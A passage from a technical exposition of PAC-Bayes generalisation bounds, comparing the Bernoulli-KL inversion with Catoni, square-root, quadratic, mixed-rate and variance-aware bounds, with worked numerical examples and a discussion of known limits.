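If kl(R̂_n(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ B, then C_β(R̂_n(Q), R(Q)) ≤ B for every β > 0. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state as a theorem that Catoni's bound holds for all β and all Q simultaneously if ln(1/δ) is replaced by ln(ξ(n)/δ). The user can therefore choose β after seeing the data. The best choice, β*, gives exactly the same certificate as inverting kl, because the gap functions kl and C_β agree at β*.

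The kl bound contains an extra term, ln ξ(n), which is 4.8 in the running example and raises the certificate from 0.1063 to 0.1071. Without this term, the kl inversion would equal Catoni's bound at the best β, as Germain and colleagues observed in 2009, but there is no proof that β can be chosen from the data without adding such a term.

The bound can also be written as a family of straight lines. The numerator in Catoni's bound has the form 1 − e^(−x), a concave function that lies on or below all of its tangents. Replacing it by the tangent at x = 0 gives, for every Q and every β,

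R(Q) ≤ (βR̂_n(Q) + B) / (1 − e^(−β)).

With β = ln 2 this is R(Q) ≤ 1.39 R̂_n(Q) + 2B, which requires no numerical inversion and gives 0.111 in the running example. Tangents at other points add a small constant and make the family exact. The one that touches the exact certificate at the running example is approximately

R(Q) ≤ 1.38 R̂_n(Q) + 1.67 B + 0.0033.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that the smallest bound in the family of linear bounds always equals the kl inversion. The Bernoulli-KL certificate is therefore a weighted sum of the empirical risk and the complexity term, plus a constant, with weights that depend on the data.

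### Searching for a good posterior

Minimising the certificate directly over Q is awkward, because it has no explicit formula and is not convex in Q. With β fixed, the problem is much easier. Catoni's bound is then smallest for the Q that minimises

β · n R̂_n(Q) + KL(Q‖P).

Since n R̂_n(Q) is the average number of mistakes on the sample, β is an exchange rate: it is the amount of extra divergence worth accepting to remove one mistake. In the running example the rate is 0.824. The change-of-measure inequality with φ(h) = −βn R̂_n(h) shows that the sum above is at least −ln E_P[exp(−βn R̂_n(h))], with equality when

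Q(h) is proportional to P(h) exp(−βn R̂_n(h)).

This distribution is called the Gibbs posterior. It gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to its prior weight multiplied by e^(−β) for every mistake the hypothesis makes.

The user can therefore alternate between computing the Gibbs posterior for the current β and inverting kl for the current posterior to set β to the log-odds ratio β*. Neither step can raise the certificate, and the final certificate is valid because the theorem holds for all β and all Q on the same event.

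For example, let n = 100 and δ = 0.05, and divide the hypotheses into three groups. Group A has prior weight 0.01 and its hypotheses each make 10 mistakes. Group B has weight 0.19 and 15 mistakes, and group C has weight 0.80 and 50 mistakes. If the posterior equals the prior, the empirical risk is 0.43, the certificate is 0.601 and β* is 0.69. The Gibbs posterior for β = 0.69 gives A weight 0.63, B weight 0.37 and C almost nothing. The certificate falls to 0.295 and β* rises to 1.13. The Gibbs posterior for β = 1.13 gives A weight 0.94 and has a certificate of 0.2887. Another round lowers the certificate only to 0.2886, because moving the remaining weight from B to A would raise the certificate through the divergence about as much as it would lower it through the empirical risk.

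Alternation does not always find the best posterior. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that the bound is not convex in the parameter, so the search can stop at a local minimum, and finding the global one is tedious.

For large neural networks, even the Gibbs posterior is impractical to compute. Users then restrict Q to a simple family, such as Gaussians over the weights, and improve it by gradient descent. García-Pérez and colleagues differentiate the equation kl(R̂_n(Q)‖q) = B, in which both R̂_n(Q) and B depend on the parameters of Q, and so obtain the gradient of the certificate q without a formula for it:

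∇q = [ q(1 − q) / (q − R̂_n(Q)) ] · ( β* ∇R̂_n(Q) + ∇B ).

The bracket is one over the slope of kl at the certificate, and the weight on the empirical risk is the same β*. In the running example the gradient is 1.38 ∇R̂_n(Q) + 1.67 ∇B, with the same coefficients as the line tangent to the certificate at that point. A gradient descent step on the certificate therefore has the same direction as a step on Catoni's objective with β set to its current best value, though the step sizes may differ.

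## The square-root form and how much it gives away

The square-root form replaces numerical inversion with a single added margin:

R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + √(B/2),

where B is still the complexity term, [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n. In the running example B is 0.02083 and the margin is 0.102, whatever the empirical risk.

### Pinsker's inequality

For two coin flips, Pinsker's inequality is

2(q − p)² ≤ kl(p‖q).

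Its proof also explains where the square-root form loses. The derivative of kl(p‖q) with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), and the divergence is zero at q = p, so for q > p

kl(p‖q) = ∫ (x − p) / (x(1 − x)) dx, with x running from p to q.

The denominator x(1 − x) is the variance of a coin flip with probability x, which is at most ¼, the value for a fair coin. Replacing it with ¼ can only make the integrand smaller, and the integral of 4(x − p) from p to q is 2(q − p)². The case q < p works the same way.

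The Bernoulli-KL theorem gives kl(R̂_n(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ B. Since 2(R(Q) − R̂_n(Q))² ≤ kl(R̂_n(Q)‖R(Q)), solving 2(R(Q) − R̂_n(Q))² ≤ B for R(Q) gives the square-root form, R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + √(B/2). The square-root form allows every value of R(Q) that the Bernoulli-KL form allows, so its certificate is never smaller for the same complexity term B.

McAllester's bound of 1999 has the same shape with a larger numerator. As Alquier states it, the margin is

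√( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8] / (2n − 1) ).

In the running example the numerator is 234, against 208 for the current version. Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, compares McAllester's bound with what a union bound gives for a finite or countable set of hypotheses. Assigning the failure probability δP(h) to each hypothesis and averaging Hoeffding's inequality over Q leads to the margin

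√( [KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ),

where H(Q) is the Shannon entropy of Q, which equals ln m if Q is uniform over m hypotheses. The square-root form has ln(2√n) in place of H(Q). At n = 10,000 that is ln 200, so the PAC-Bayes bound is better than the union bound once Q spreads over more than 200 hypotheses. For a continuous posterior the entropy argument fails altogether.

### The linear bound and its parameter

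The other derivation does not use kl. With the linear gap, the general theorem gives Catoni's bound from the first section,

R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + λ/(8n) + A/λ, with A = KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ),

for a λ fixed before the data. The term λ/(8n) grows with λ and the term A/λ shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

λ* = √(8nA),

and the margin is then √(A/(2n)). This is the square-root form without the term ln(2√n). In the running example it would be 0.1007 instead of 0.1021, and at an empirical risk of 0.5 the certificate would be 0.6007, very slightly below the 0.6010 of the Bernoulli-KL form. The linear bound can win there because its complexity term is smaller.

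But λ* contains KL(Q‖P), which the user learns only after training, and the guarantee does not cover a λ chosen then.

A wrong λ multiplies the best margin by

½ (λ/λ* + λ*/λ).

Setting λ to twice or half λ* makes the margin 25% larger, while being off by a factor of 10 makes it five times as large. The user therefore does not need to know λ* exactly and can choose λ from a grid. Alquier proves that the bound holds for all λ in a finite grid Λ at once if ln(1/δ) is replaced by ln(|Λ|/δ), where |Λ| is the number of values in the grid. Three grids between 1 and n give the following margins in the running example.

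| Grid | Number of values | Added to A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, …, 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.1030 |
| Powers of e | 10 | 2.3 | 0.1061 |
| Powers of 1.1 | 97 | 4.6 | at most 0.1020 |

Alquier prefers the powers of e to the whole numbers because the term they add to the numerator grows like ln ln n instead of ln n. Here the whole numbers do better, since an extra 7 in a numerator above 200 loosens the bound less than missing λ* by a factor of 1.36. Powers of 1.1 avoid both problems. The best margin equals λ*/(4n), so a grid that ends at n covers margins up to 0.25, and larger margins need a longer grid.

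Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide up the possible values of the divergence instead of the values of λ. Their method sorts posteriors into bins according to whether KL(Q‖P) is at most 1, between 1 and 2, and so on up to n. Within a bin the divergence is known to within 1, so the user can compute a nearly optimal λ for that bin before seeing any data. A union bound over the n bins gives the margin

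√( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(en/δ)] / (2n) ),

or 0.103 in the running example. Their paper points out that this works even where λ* has no explicit formula, whereas designing a grid requires one.

For any A > 0, √(A/(2n)) is the smallest value of λ/(8n) + A/λ over λ > 0. The square-root form obtained from Pinsker's inequality is therefore equivalent to the linear bound holding for every λ > 0 simultaneously, with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). At n = 10,000, this replacement adds ln 200, the same amount as a union bound over a grid of 200 values of λ.

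### The variance of a coin flip

In the running example, at an empirical risk of 0, the square-root certificate is 0.102 and the Bernoulli-KL certificate is 0.021. At an empirical risk of 0.02 they are 0.122 and 0.063, and at 0.5 they are 0.602 and 0.601. The square-root certificate is thus about five times as large as the Bernoulli-KL certificate at 0, but almost equal to it at 0.5.

Audibert derives from the Bernoulli-KL form a bound that makes the reason visible:

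R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + √( 2 R̂_n(Q)(1 − R̂_n(Q)) B ) + 4B/3.

The square-root margin √(B/2) equals √(2 · ¼ · B), which is the middle term of Audibert's bound with the variance R̂_n(Q)(1 − R̂_n(Q)) set to ¼, its value at an empirical risk of ½. At an empirical risk of 0.05, the variance is 0.0475 and the middle term is 0.044, compared with 0.102 for the square-root margin.

When the empirical risk is 0, the middle term vanishes and only a multiple of B remains. If the divergence stays fixed, B shrinks like 1/n and √(B/2) like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The faster rate is possible because a hypothesis with true risk q makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − q)^n, which is roughly e^(−nq). This probability falls to e^(−a) when q is only about a/n.

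Suppose the sample grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples while the divergence stays at 200 and there are still no mistakes. The square-root certificate falls from 0.102 to 0.0103, and the Bernoulli-KL certificate falls from 0.0206 to 0.00021. The square-root form would need about 247,000 examples to reach the 0.0206 that the Bernoulli-KL form gives with 10,000. If the divergence grows in proportion to n, neither certificate tends to 0.

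For a fixed empirical risk p between 0 and 1, both margins shrink like 1/√n, and the ratio of the Bernoulli-KL margin to the square-root margin approaches 2√(p(1 − p)) as n grows. For p = 0.05 this limit is 0.44, but at n = 10,000 the ratio is still 0.56 because the term proportional to B is not yet negligible. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) also warns that Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound significantly, especially when the empirical risk is near 0.

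### Sharper caps on the variance

Any upper limit on x(1 − x) between p and q gives a lower limit on kl(p‖q), and a better limit than ¼ gives a tighter certificate. Since x is at most q and 1 − x is at most 1, the variance is at most q, and the integral gives

kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)² / (2q) for p < q.

This refined Pinsker inequality is stronger than the original whenever q is below ¼.

A different refinement, due to Erik Ordentlich and Marcelo Weinberger in 2005, looks only at q:

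kl(p‖q) ≥ φ(q)(q − p)², with φ(q) = ln((1 − q)/q) / (1 − 2q).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives an elementary proof. The smallest value of φ is 2, at q = ½, so this inequality is always at least as strong as Pinsker's, and it holds for q on either side of p. The two sides are equal at p = 1 − q, so no larger factor that depends only on q could hold for every p. Because φ(q) has to work for every p, it is weak for certificates, where p is below q and both are usually small. At q = 0.01, φ(q) is 4.7, while the factor 1/(2q), which is valid when p ≤ q, is 50.

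With the cap q, the condition kl(p‖q) ≤ B implies

q ≤ p + √(2qB),

which has q on both sides. Two well-known bounds differ only in how they remove it from the right.

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, use the fact that √(2qB) is at most λq/2 + B/λ for every λ > 0. Collecting the terms in q gives

R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + B/(λ(1 − λ/2)), for all λ between 0 and 2.

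Unlike the linear bound, this λ-bound holds for all its λ simultaneously, because the only random event in the proof is the one behind the Bernoulli-KL theorem. The user may therefore put in the best value,

λ = 2 / ( √(2R̂_n(Q)/B + 1) + 1 ),

which is 0.587 at an empirical risk of 0.05 in the running example and gives a certificate of 0.121.

In *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), Omar Rivasplata and colleagues instead treat the inequality as a quadratic in √q. Its solution is √q ≤ √(p + B/2) + √(B/2), and squaring gives the quadratic bound

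R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + B + √(2 R̂_n(Q) B + B²).

Solving the quadratic gives the same value as the λ-bound at its best λ, because the inequality √(2qB) ≤ λq/2 + B/λ becomes an equality at λ = √(2B/q). The λ-bound is still useful because, with λ fixed, it is a weighted sum of the empirical risk and the divergence.

Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound of 2013 is looser. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note, it follows from the quadratic bound, because √(2 R̂_n(Q) B + B²) is at most √(2 R̂_n(Q) B) + B:

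R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + √(2 R̂_n(Q) B) + 2B.

### The mixed-rate bound

At an empirical risk of 0, the λ-bound and the quadratic bound both give 2B, twice what the Bernoulli-KL form gives. The loss comes from capping the variance at q. When p = 0, the integrand in the formula for kl is 1/(1 − x), which is at least 1, but the cap replaces it with x/q, whose average over 0 to q is ½.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid this by starting from the straight lines of the previous section, which hold for every β > 0:

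R(Q) ≤ (βR̂_n(Q) + B) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Their proof replaces β in the numerator by the larger quantity ½(e^β − e^(−β)). With u = e^β − 1, the inequality simplifies to

R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + B + u R̂_n(Q)/2 + B/u.

The best u is √(2B/R̂_n(Q)), and the result is the mixed-rate bound

R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + B + √(2 R̂_n(Q) B).

The bound is so named because it combines a term that shrinks like 1/n with one that shrinks like 1/√n. It is the quadratic bound without the B² under the root, so it is always at least as tight, and it equals B when the empirical risk is 0. García-Pérez and colleagues derived the same formula in 2025 by proving a new lower bound on kl, and they present it as a refinement of Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound.

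They also sharpen the quadratic bound. For x between p and q, x is at most q and 1 − x is at most 1 − p, so the variance x(1 − x) is also at most q(1 − p). This replaces B with (1 − p)B in the quadratic bound. The improvement is small when p is small and large when p is large.

An even lower cap is q(1 − q), which *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) uses in what it calls a localized Pinsker inequality. For a certificate this cap is safe only if q is at most ½, because x(1 − x) increases up to that point and decreases afterwards. Solving the resulting quadratic gives the certificate

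[ p + B + √(2p(1 − p)B + B²) ] / (1 + 2B),

which is valid if it comes out at ½ or less. At an empirical risk of 0.5 in the running example it would be 0.600, below the 0.601 of the exact inversion, and the theorem does not support it.

Here are the certificates for the running example, with p for the empirical risk.

| Form | Certificate | p = 0 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
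| Square-root | p + √(B/2) | 0.102 | 0.122 | 0.152 | 0.602 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | p + √(2pB) + 2B | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.137 | 0.686 |
| λ-bound, best λ | (p + B/λ)/(1 − λ/2) | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.667 |
| Quadratic | p + B + √(2pB + B²) | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.667 |
| Cap q(1 − p) | quadratic, with (1 − p)B for B | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.118 | 0.613 |
| Cap q(1 − q) | formula above | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.115 | not valid |
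| Mixed-rate | p + B + √(2pB) | 0.021 | 0.070 | 0.116 | 0.665 |
| Bernoulli-KL | numerical inversion | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.601 |

All these bounds are relaxations of the Bernoulli-KL form, and none of them is the tightest everywhere. The quadratic bound is tighter than the square-root form only when the certificate is below ¼, which in the running example means an empirical risk below 0.148. The mixed-rate bound is tighter than the square-root form up to an empirical risk of 0.158. García-Pérez and colleagues compared the explicit bounds in their study (which does not include the cap q(1 − q)) for each pair of p and B, and found that one of three bounds is always the tightest. In the running example, the mixed-rate bound is the tightest up to an empirical risk of about 0.07, the cap q(1 − p) from there to 0.22, the square-root form from 0.22 to 0.68, and the cap q(1 − p) again above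 that.

García-Pérez and colleagues object to earlier accounts, including Alquier's, that call Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound better or more refined than the square-root form, because which bound is better depends strongly on the empirical risk and the complexity term. At an empirical risk of 0.5, Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound is worse by 0.084.

### Where the square-root form is still the right tool

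The square-root form is hard to beat for understanding a bound rather than reporting a number. Its margin does not depend on the empirical risk, and it limits the gap between empirical and true risk in both directions, so a user can plan a sample size before training. A margin of ε needs about [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2ε²) examples, which is about 42,000 for a divergence of 200 and a margin of 0.05. This estimate is safe, but larger than necessary if the empirical risk turns out to be small. It is nearly exact for tasks where the best achievable error is between about 0.3 and 0.7.

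The square-root form also extends to losses that have no upper limit. Call a loss sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every hypothesis h and every t > 0, the average of exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h, Z))) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), which is its exact value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. By Hoeffding's inequality, losses between 0 and 1 satisfy this with σ = ½. The Bernoulli-KL form has no direct counterpart for such losses, because kl(p‖q) makes sense only for numbers between 0 and 1. The proof of the linear bound, however, needs only the exponential moment, and λ/(8n) simply becomes λσ²/(2n). Using their bins for the divergence, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues obtain

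R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + σ √( 2[KL(Q‖P) + ln(en/δ)] / n ),

for every posterior whose divergence is at most n. For σ = 2 the margin in the running example is 0.413, four times the margin for σ = ½. The user must know σ, or an upper limit on it, before seeing the data. Slightly heavier tails add a second term, proportional to the complexity term itself, and the bound then has a fast and a slow part much like the mixed-rate bound.

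The case for the square-root form is weaker in optimisation. With λ fixed, minimising the linear bound over posteriors means minimising λR̂_n(Q) + KL(Q‖P). This problem is convex over all distributions, and its solution is a Gibbs posterior. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) notes that the square root need not be convex in the posterior, even though the divergence is.

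The margin is not convex in the posterior, as an example with two hypotheses shows. One has prior weight e^(−20) and the other has the rest. As the posterior moves from the second hypothesis to the first, the divergence rises from almost 0 to 20, and it is 9.3 when the posterior is split equally between them. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margins at the start, middle and end are 0.0204, 0.0297 and 0.0376. The middle value is larger than the average of the two ends, which is 0.0290.

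The λ-bound is as convenient as the linear bound and usually gives a better certificate, since good predictors tend to have risks below ¼. It is convex in Q for fixed λ and convex in λ for fixed Q, so the user can minimise over each in turn, but it is not jointly convex. Inserting the best Q for each λ gives a curve in λ alone, and Thiemann and colleagues find that this curve can be non-convex even with just two hypotheses, with empirical risks of 0 and 0.5. They also prove conditions under which the curve still has a single minimum and the alternation finds it. In their experiments the curve had a single minimum even when the conditions failed.

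Someone who trains with the square-root form, the λ-bound or the quadratic bound as the objective can still compute the certificate by inverting kl for the final Q, without increasing the failure probability. At an empirical risk of 0.05, the inversion lowers the certificate from the square-root form's 0.152 to 0.107 without changing the predictor.

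## How close the Bernoulli-KL form is to the best possible

The square-root, quadratic and mixed-rate bounds are all relaxations of the Bernoulli-KL form, so comparing them with it cannot show how much that form could be improved. A held-out test set gives an independent benchmark.

### Certificates from a test set

Suppose a user trains a predictor h on some data and then counts its mistakes on n fresh examples. The Chernoff test-set bound is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

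kl(R̂_n(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n,

and inverting kl gives the certificate. For a loss of 0 or 1 there is also an exact version, from John Langford's 2005 tutorial, which *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) restates. If the predictor makes k mistakes, the certificate is the largest q for which

Σ C(n,j) q^j (1 − q)^(n−j) ≥ δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

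In words, it is the largest true risk at which k or fewer mistakes would still have probability δ. The Chernoff bound is a looser version.

When Q = P, the Bernoulli-KL form differs from the Chernoff bound only by the term ln(2√n)/n. With 10,000 examples and an empirical risk of 0.05, this term raises the certificate from 0.0555 to 0.0594. With 30 examples and δ = 0.1, the increase is much larger.

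| Certificate from 30 examples | No mistakes | 3 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.074 | 0.209 |
| Chernoff | 0.074 | 0.255 |
| Bernoulli-KL with Q = P | 0.145 | 0.340 |

The Chernoff bound avoids the logarithm because it concerns a single hypothesis. If that hypothesis has true risk r, the certificate fails only when the empirical risk is at or below a threshold that depends on r, n and δ but not on the sample. The proof can therefore fix β in Catoni's gap function in advance, at the best value for that threshold. In the PAC-Bayes proof, a single β would have to suit every posterior.

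Test-set and PAC-Bayes certificates use data differently. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) describes each as an exchange between a learner and a verifier. For a test-set certificate, the learner hands over a finished predictor and the verifier then draws the data. For a PAC-Bayes certificate, the learner hands over only the prior, and the verifier then draws the data and gives them to the learner, who may train on all of them. A test-set certificate therefore needs examples that cannot be used to improve the predictor, whereas a PAC-Bayes certificate gets looser as KL(Q‖P) grows.

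In the running example, the Bernoulli-KL form gives a much looser certificate than held-out data would. A user who trained on 5,000 of the 10,000 examples and saw 5% mistakes on the rest would have an exact certificate of 0.055, against 0.107 for the Bernoulli-KL form at the same empirical risk. The two certificates would be equal only if training on half the data doubled the test error to about 10%.

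Foong and colleagues report that Langford compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds in 2005 on datasets of about 145 examples, and the test-set bounds were still tighter. PAC-Bayes ought to compare better on smaller datasets, because holding out examples for testing harms the predictor more.

### The limit for every gap function

Foong and colleagues asked how much of this loss comes from the choice of gap function. Write B₀ for the complexity term without the logarithm of the exponential moment,

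B₀ = [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/n,

and call kl⁻¹(R̂_n(Q), B₀) the log-free certificate. They prove that, for any sample and any posterior, no convex gap function in the general PAC-Bayes theorem gives a smaller certificate than this one.

The proof comes down to a single inequality. A convex gap function Δ(r̂, r) is the upper envelope of planes a r̂ + b r − c that lie on or below it (apart from technical conditions at the boundary). Its exponential moment is therefore at least that of any one of these planes, which the binomial distribution gives exactly. For every r,

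ln I(n)/n ≥ b r − c + ln(1 − r + r e^a).

Subtracting this from the height of the plane at (r̂, r) cancels b and c:

a r̂ + b r − c − ln I(n)/n ≤ a r̂ − ln(1 − r + r e^a).

The right-hand side is Catoni's gap function C_β(r̂, r) with β = −a, and it never exceeds kl(r̂‖r). As this holds for every plane,

Δ(r̂, r) ≤ kl(r̂‖r) + ln I(n)/n.

For any r with kl(R̂_n(Q)‖r) ≤ B₀, the value of Δ(R̂_n(Q), r) is at most B₀ + ln I(n)/n, which is the limit that the theorem sets for Δ. The bound based on Δ therefore cannot rule out any such r, so its certificate is at least as large as the log-free one.

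In the running example, at an empirical risk of 0.05, a better gap function could therefore lower the Bernoulli-KL certificate by at most 0.0008. With n = 30, δ = 0.1, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a divergence of 1, the log-free certificate is 0.161 and the Bernoulli-KL certificate is 0.232.

Nobody has proved that the log-free certificate is valid, because it amounts to choosing β in Catoni's bound after seeing the sample, and that bound requires β to be fixed beforehand. For any gap function fixed in advance, the average certificate over samples is at least as large as the average log-free certificate.

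A single Catoni bound can do poorly by this measure. Foong and colleagues give an example with n = 30 and δ = 0.1 in which the empirical risk is always ½ and the divergence is 1 or 100 with equal probability. The best fixed β gives an average certificate of 0.943, compared with 0.887 for the Bernoulli-KL form. The log-free average is 0.861. (The paper prints 0.836 for the Bernoulli-KL form, which must be a slip, since it is below the log-free average.) The Catoni bound is looser here because it uses the same β for two very different divergences.

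### Experiments with 30 and 60 examples

To see how tight the bounds could be in practice, Foong and colleagues built a setting where they could optimise everything. Each task was to classify points on a line between −2 and 2. For each one, they drew a smooth random function and labelled each point by the function's sign, keeping only tasks with roughly equal numbers of the two labels. Each dataset had 30 or 60 examples, and δ was 0.1.

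Neural networks trained on 80,000 such tasks learned to turn a dataset into a Gaussian posterior over linear classifiers, with the average certificate as the training objective. Each PAC-Bayes bound had its own network, and training also tuned the bound's β or gap function where that was free. The test-set method used a network trained to minimise the error on held-out points. The final comparison used the average certificates on 1,024 new tasks.

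They also used between 0 and 80% of each dataset to choose the prior and computed the bound on the rest, while the posterior could use all the examples. The test-set method split its data in the same proportions for training and testing.

The Bernoulli-KL form gave the loosest certificates. Catoni's bound, the learned gap function and the log-free formula gave almost identical values, so on these tasks another gap function could hardly improve on Catoni's bound with a well-chosen β. With 40% of the data used for the prior, Catoni's bound and the learned gap function were slightly tighter than the best Chernoff test-set bound. The exact binomial bound was tighter than all of them, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing.

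At the 40% split, the test-set predictor had the better certificate, but its true risk was about twice that of the PAC-Bayes predictor. With 30 examples, this split leaves 18 for testing, and even a perfect score on 18 examples cannot certify a risk below 0.120.

These results show PAC-Bayes under favourable conditions, because few users have 80,000 similar tasks on which to tune a prior and a β. The comparison of splits also omits a union bound over them, so the smallest value on each curve is an illustration, not a certificate.

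### The logarithm since 2021

The paper ends with two open problems. The first is whether some gap function always attains the average log-free certificate. If so, that certificate would be valid, which would settle a question Langford posed in 2002. The second is to find a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the exact binomial bound when Q = P. The general theorem cannot give such a bound, because even the log-free certificate reduces only to the Chernoff bound.

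*Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) shows that kl is the best gap function for bounds on the risk averaged over both samples and hypotheses, and that these bounds do not need the extra logarithm. The averaged risks are fixed numbers, so the best β does not depend on the sample and the proof can use it. For a certificate computed from one sample, their kl bound still includes the logarithm.

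In 2025, Guan and colleagues removed the term from a high-probability bound, but only for single hypotheses from a finite set with a uniform prior, a case that a union bound already handles. They describe the general question as open. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) still states the Bernoulli-KL form with ln(2√n/δ).

### Losses other than 0 and 1

The lower limit of Foong and colleagues applies to bounds that use only the average loss. The average determines the variance when every loss is 0 or 1, but not for other losses. Suppose a fixed hypothesis has losses on 10,000 examples that average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The Chernoff bound treats these losses as coin flips with a standard deviation of 0.46, and gives a margin of 0.0113 at δ = 0.05.

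The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample variance V̂ instead. As Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, state it for losses between 0 and 1,

R(h) ≤ R̂_n(h) + √( 2V̂ ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Here the margin is 0.0014, an eighth of the Chernoff margin. But for a 0/1 loss with 5% mistakes, the margin is 0.0068, larger than the Chernoff margin of 0.0055, because this bound has worse constants.

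Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin proved a PAC-Bayes version in 2013. They started from an earlier PAC-Bayes bound that required the user to know the true variance. They bounded that variance from the sample, also by a PAC-Bayes argument, and substituted the result into the earlier bound. The margin is then of order √(V̂B), with V̂ averaged over Q, and falls to order B when the variance is small enough.

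Zakaria Mhammedi, Peter Grünwald and Benjamin Guedj later found a one-step alternative, the unexpected Bernstein bound. It replaces the variance with the average squared loss V̂₂. For losses of at most 1 and a γ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance,

R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + V̂₂ (−ln(1 − γ) − γ)/γ + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(γn).

Such bounds are most useful for excess losses. The excess loss of h is its 0/1 loss minus that of a reference predictor trained on other data. It is 0 when both predictors are right or both are wrong, and −1 or 1 otherwise. If the two rarely differ, its variance is small even if both often make mistakes. The user bounds the excess risk with PAC-Bayes and the reference predictor's risk with a test-set bound, which does not involve the divergence.

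Wu and Seldin's split-kl bound applies the Bernoulli-KL form twice. It writes a loss between a and b as μ + Z⁺ − Z⁻, where μ is a fixed number, Z⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds μ and Z⁻ the amount by which it falls short. With half of δ for each part,

R(Q) ≤ μ + (b − μ) U − (μ − a) L.

U is the upper kl limit for the average of Z⁺/(b − μ), and L is the lower kl limit for the average of Z⁻/(μ − a), both with complexity term [KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ)]/n. If the loss takes only three values and μ is the middle one, Z⁺ and Z⁻ are scaled Bernoulli variables, which suit the kl bound.

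Suppose that in the running example the excess loss is +1 on 1% of the examples, −1 on 1% and 0 on the rest. With the excess loss rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1, the ordinary Bernoulli-KL form bounds the excess risk by 0.202. The unexpected Bernstein bound gives 0.049, including a union bound over five values of γ, and split-kl gives 0.045.

Wu and Seldin simulated 100 such three-valued losses without a posterior, varying the probability of a zero. Plain kl was best when there were no zeros. When zeros were frequent, split-kl and unexpected Bernstein were better than kl. Split-kl beat every other bound when the probability of a zero was in the middle of its range and most of the non-zero losses were +1. Empirical Bernstein was worse than the others almost everywhere.

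On real datasets with linear classifiers, the plain Bernoulli-KL form did about as well as the other two. All three used priors learned from half of the data, and Wu and Seldin suggest that this made the divergence too small for the variance to matter much. The plain form is therefore the natural choice for 0/1 losses. The variance-aware bounds are worth trying when the losses cluster around a value between the extremes and the divergence is large.

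### A learnable problem with a large divergence

No choice of gap function helps if KL(Q‖P) is too large. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) shows that this can happen on a very easy problem. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, and the label is −1 up to some unknown threshold and +1 above it. Whatever the value of N, fewer than 50 examples are enough for any rule that picks a threshold consistent with the data to have a risk below ¼ with probability at least 0.99.

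The divergence can depend on N. If there are N = 2^64 thresholds with equal prior weight, and the posterior is a single threshold consistent with 50 examples, the divergence is 64 ln 2 = 44.4. The Bernoulli-KL certificate is then 0.63, although there are no training errors. If the same threshold made no mistakes on a test set of 50 further examples, the certificate from that test set would be 0.058.

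In this example, if the inputs are uniformly distributed, a posterior that spreads its weight over all consistent thresholds brings the divergence down to 3 or 4 and the certificate to about 0.17. Livni and Moran prove that no learning algorithm can keep both the divergence and the risk small for every distribution of inputs. For any learning algorithm, any sample size and any number K, there is a large enough N and a distribution of inputs for which, with probability at least 1/16, either KL(Q‖P) exceeds K or the risk exceeds ¼. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with knowledge of the distribution.

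The argument starts with algorithms that use only the labels and the order of the inputs, not their actual values. The inputs are uniform over the N numbers, and the true threshold is in the middle. If the algorithm learns, its probability of answering +1 must rise from near 0 to near 1 as the input moves past the n examples from left to right, so it must jump by at least about 1/n at one of them. If that example moves to another place between its neighbours, the order is unchanged, so the algorithm behaves as before and the jump moves with the example. A single prior would have to be close to posteriors with jumps at a huge number of different places, but for most of them the divergence is at least of order (ln N)/n², up to logarithmic factors.

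An arbitrary algorithm may use the actual values of the inputs. But by Ramsey theory, which studies the regular patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure, there is a subset of the inputs on which the algorithm behaves almost as if it used only their order. The hard distribution is uniform on that subset.

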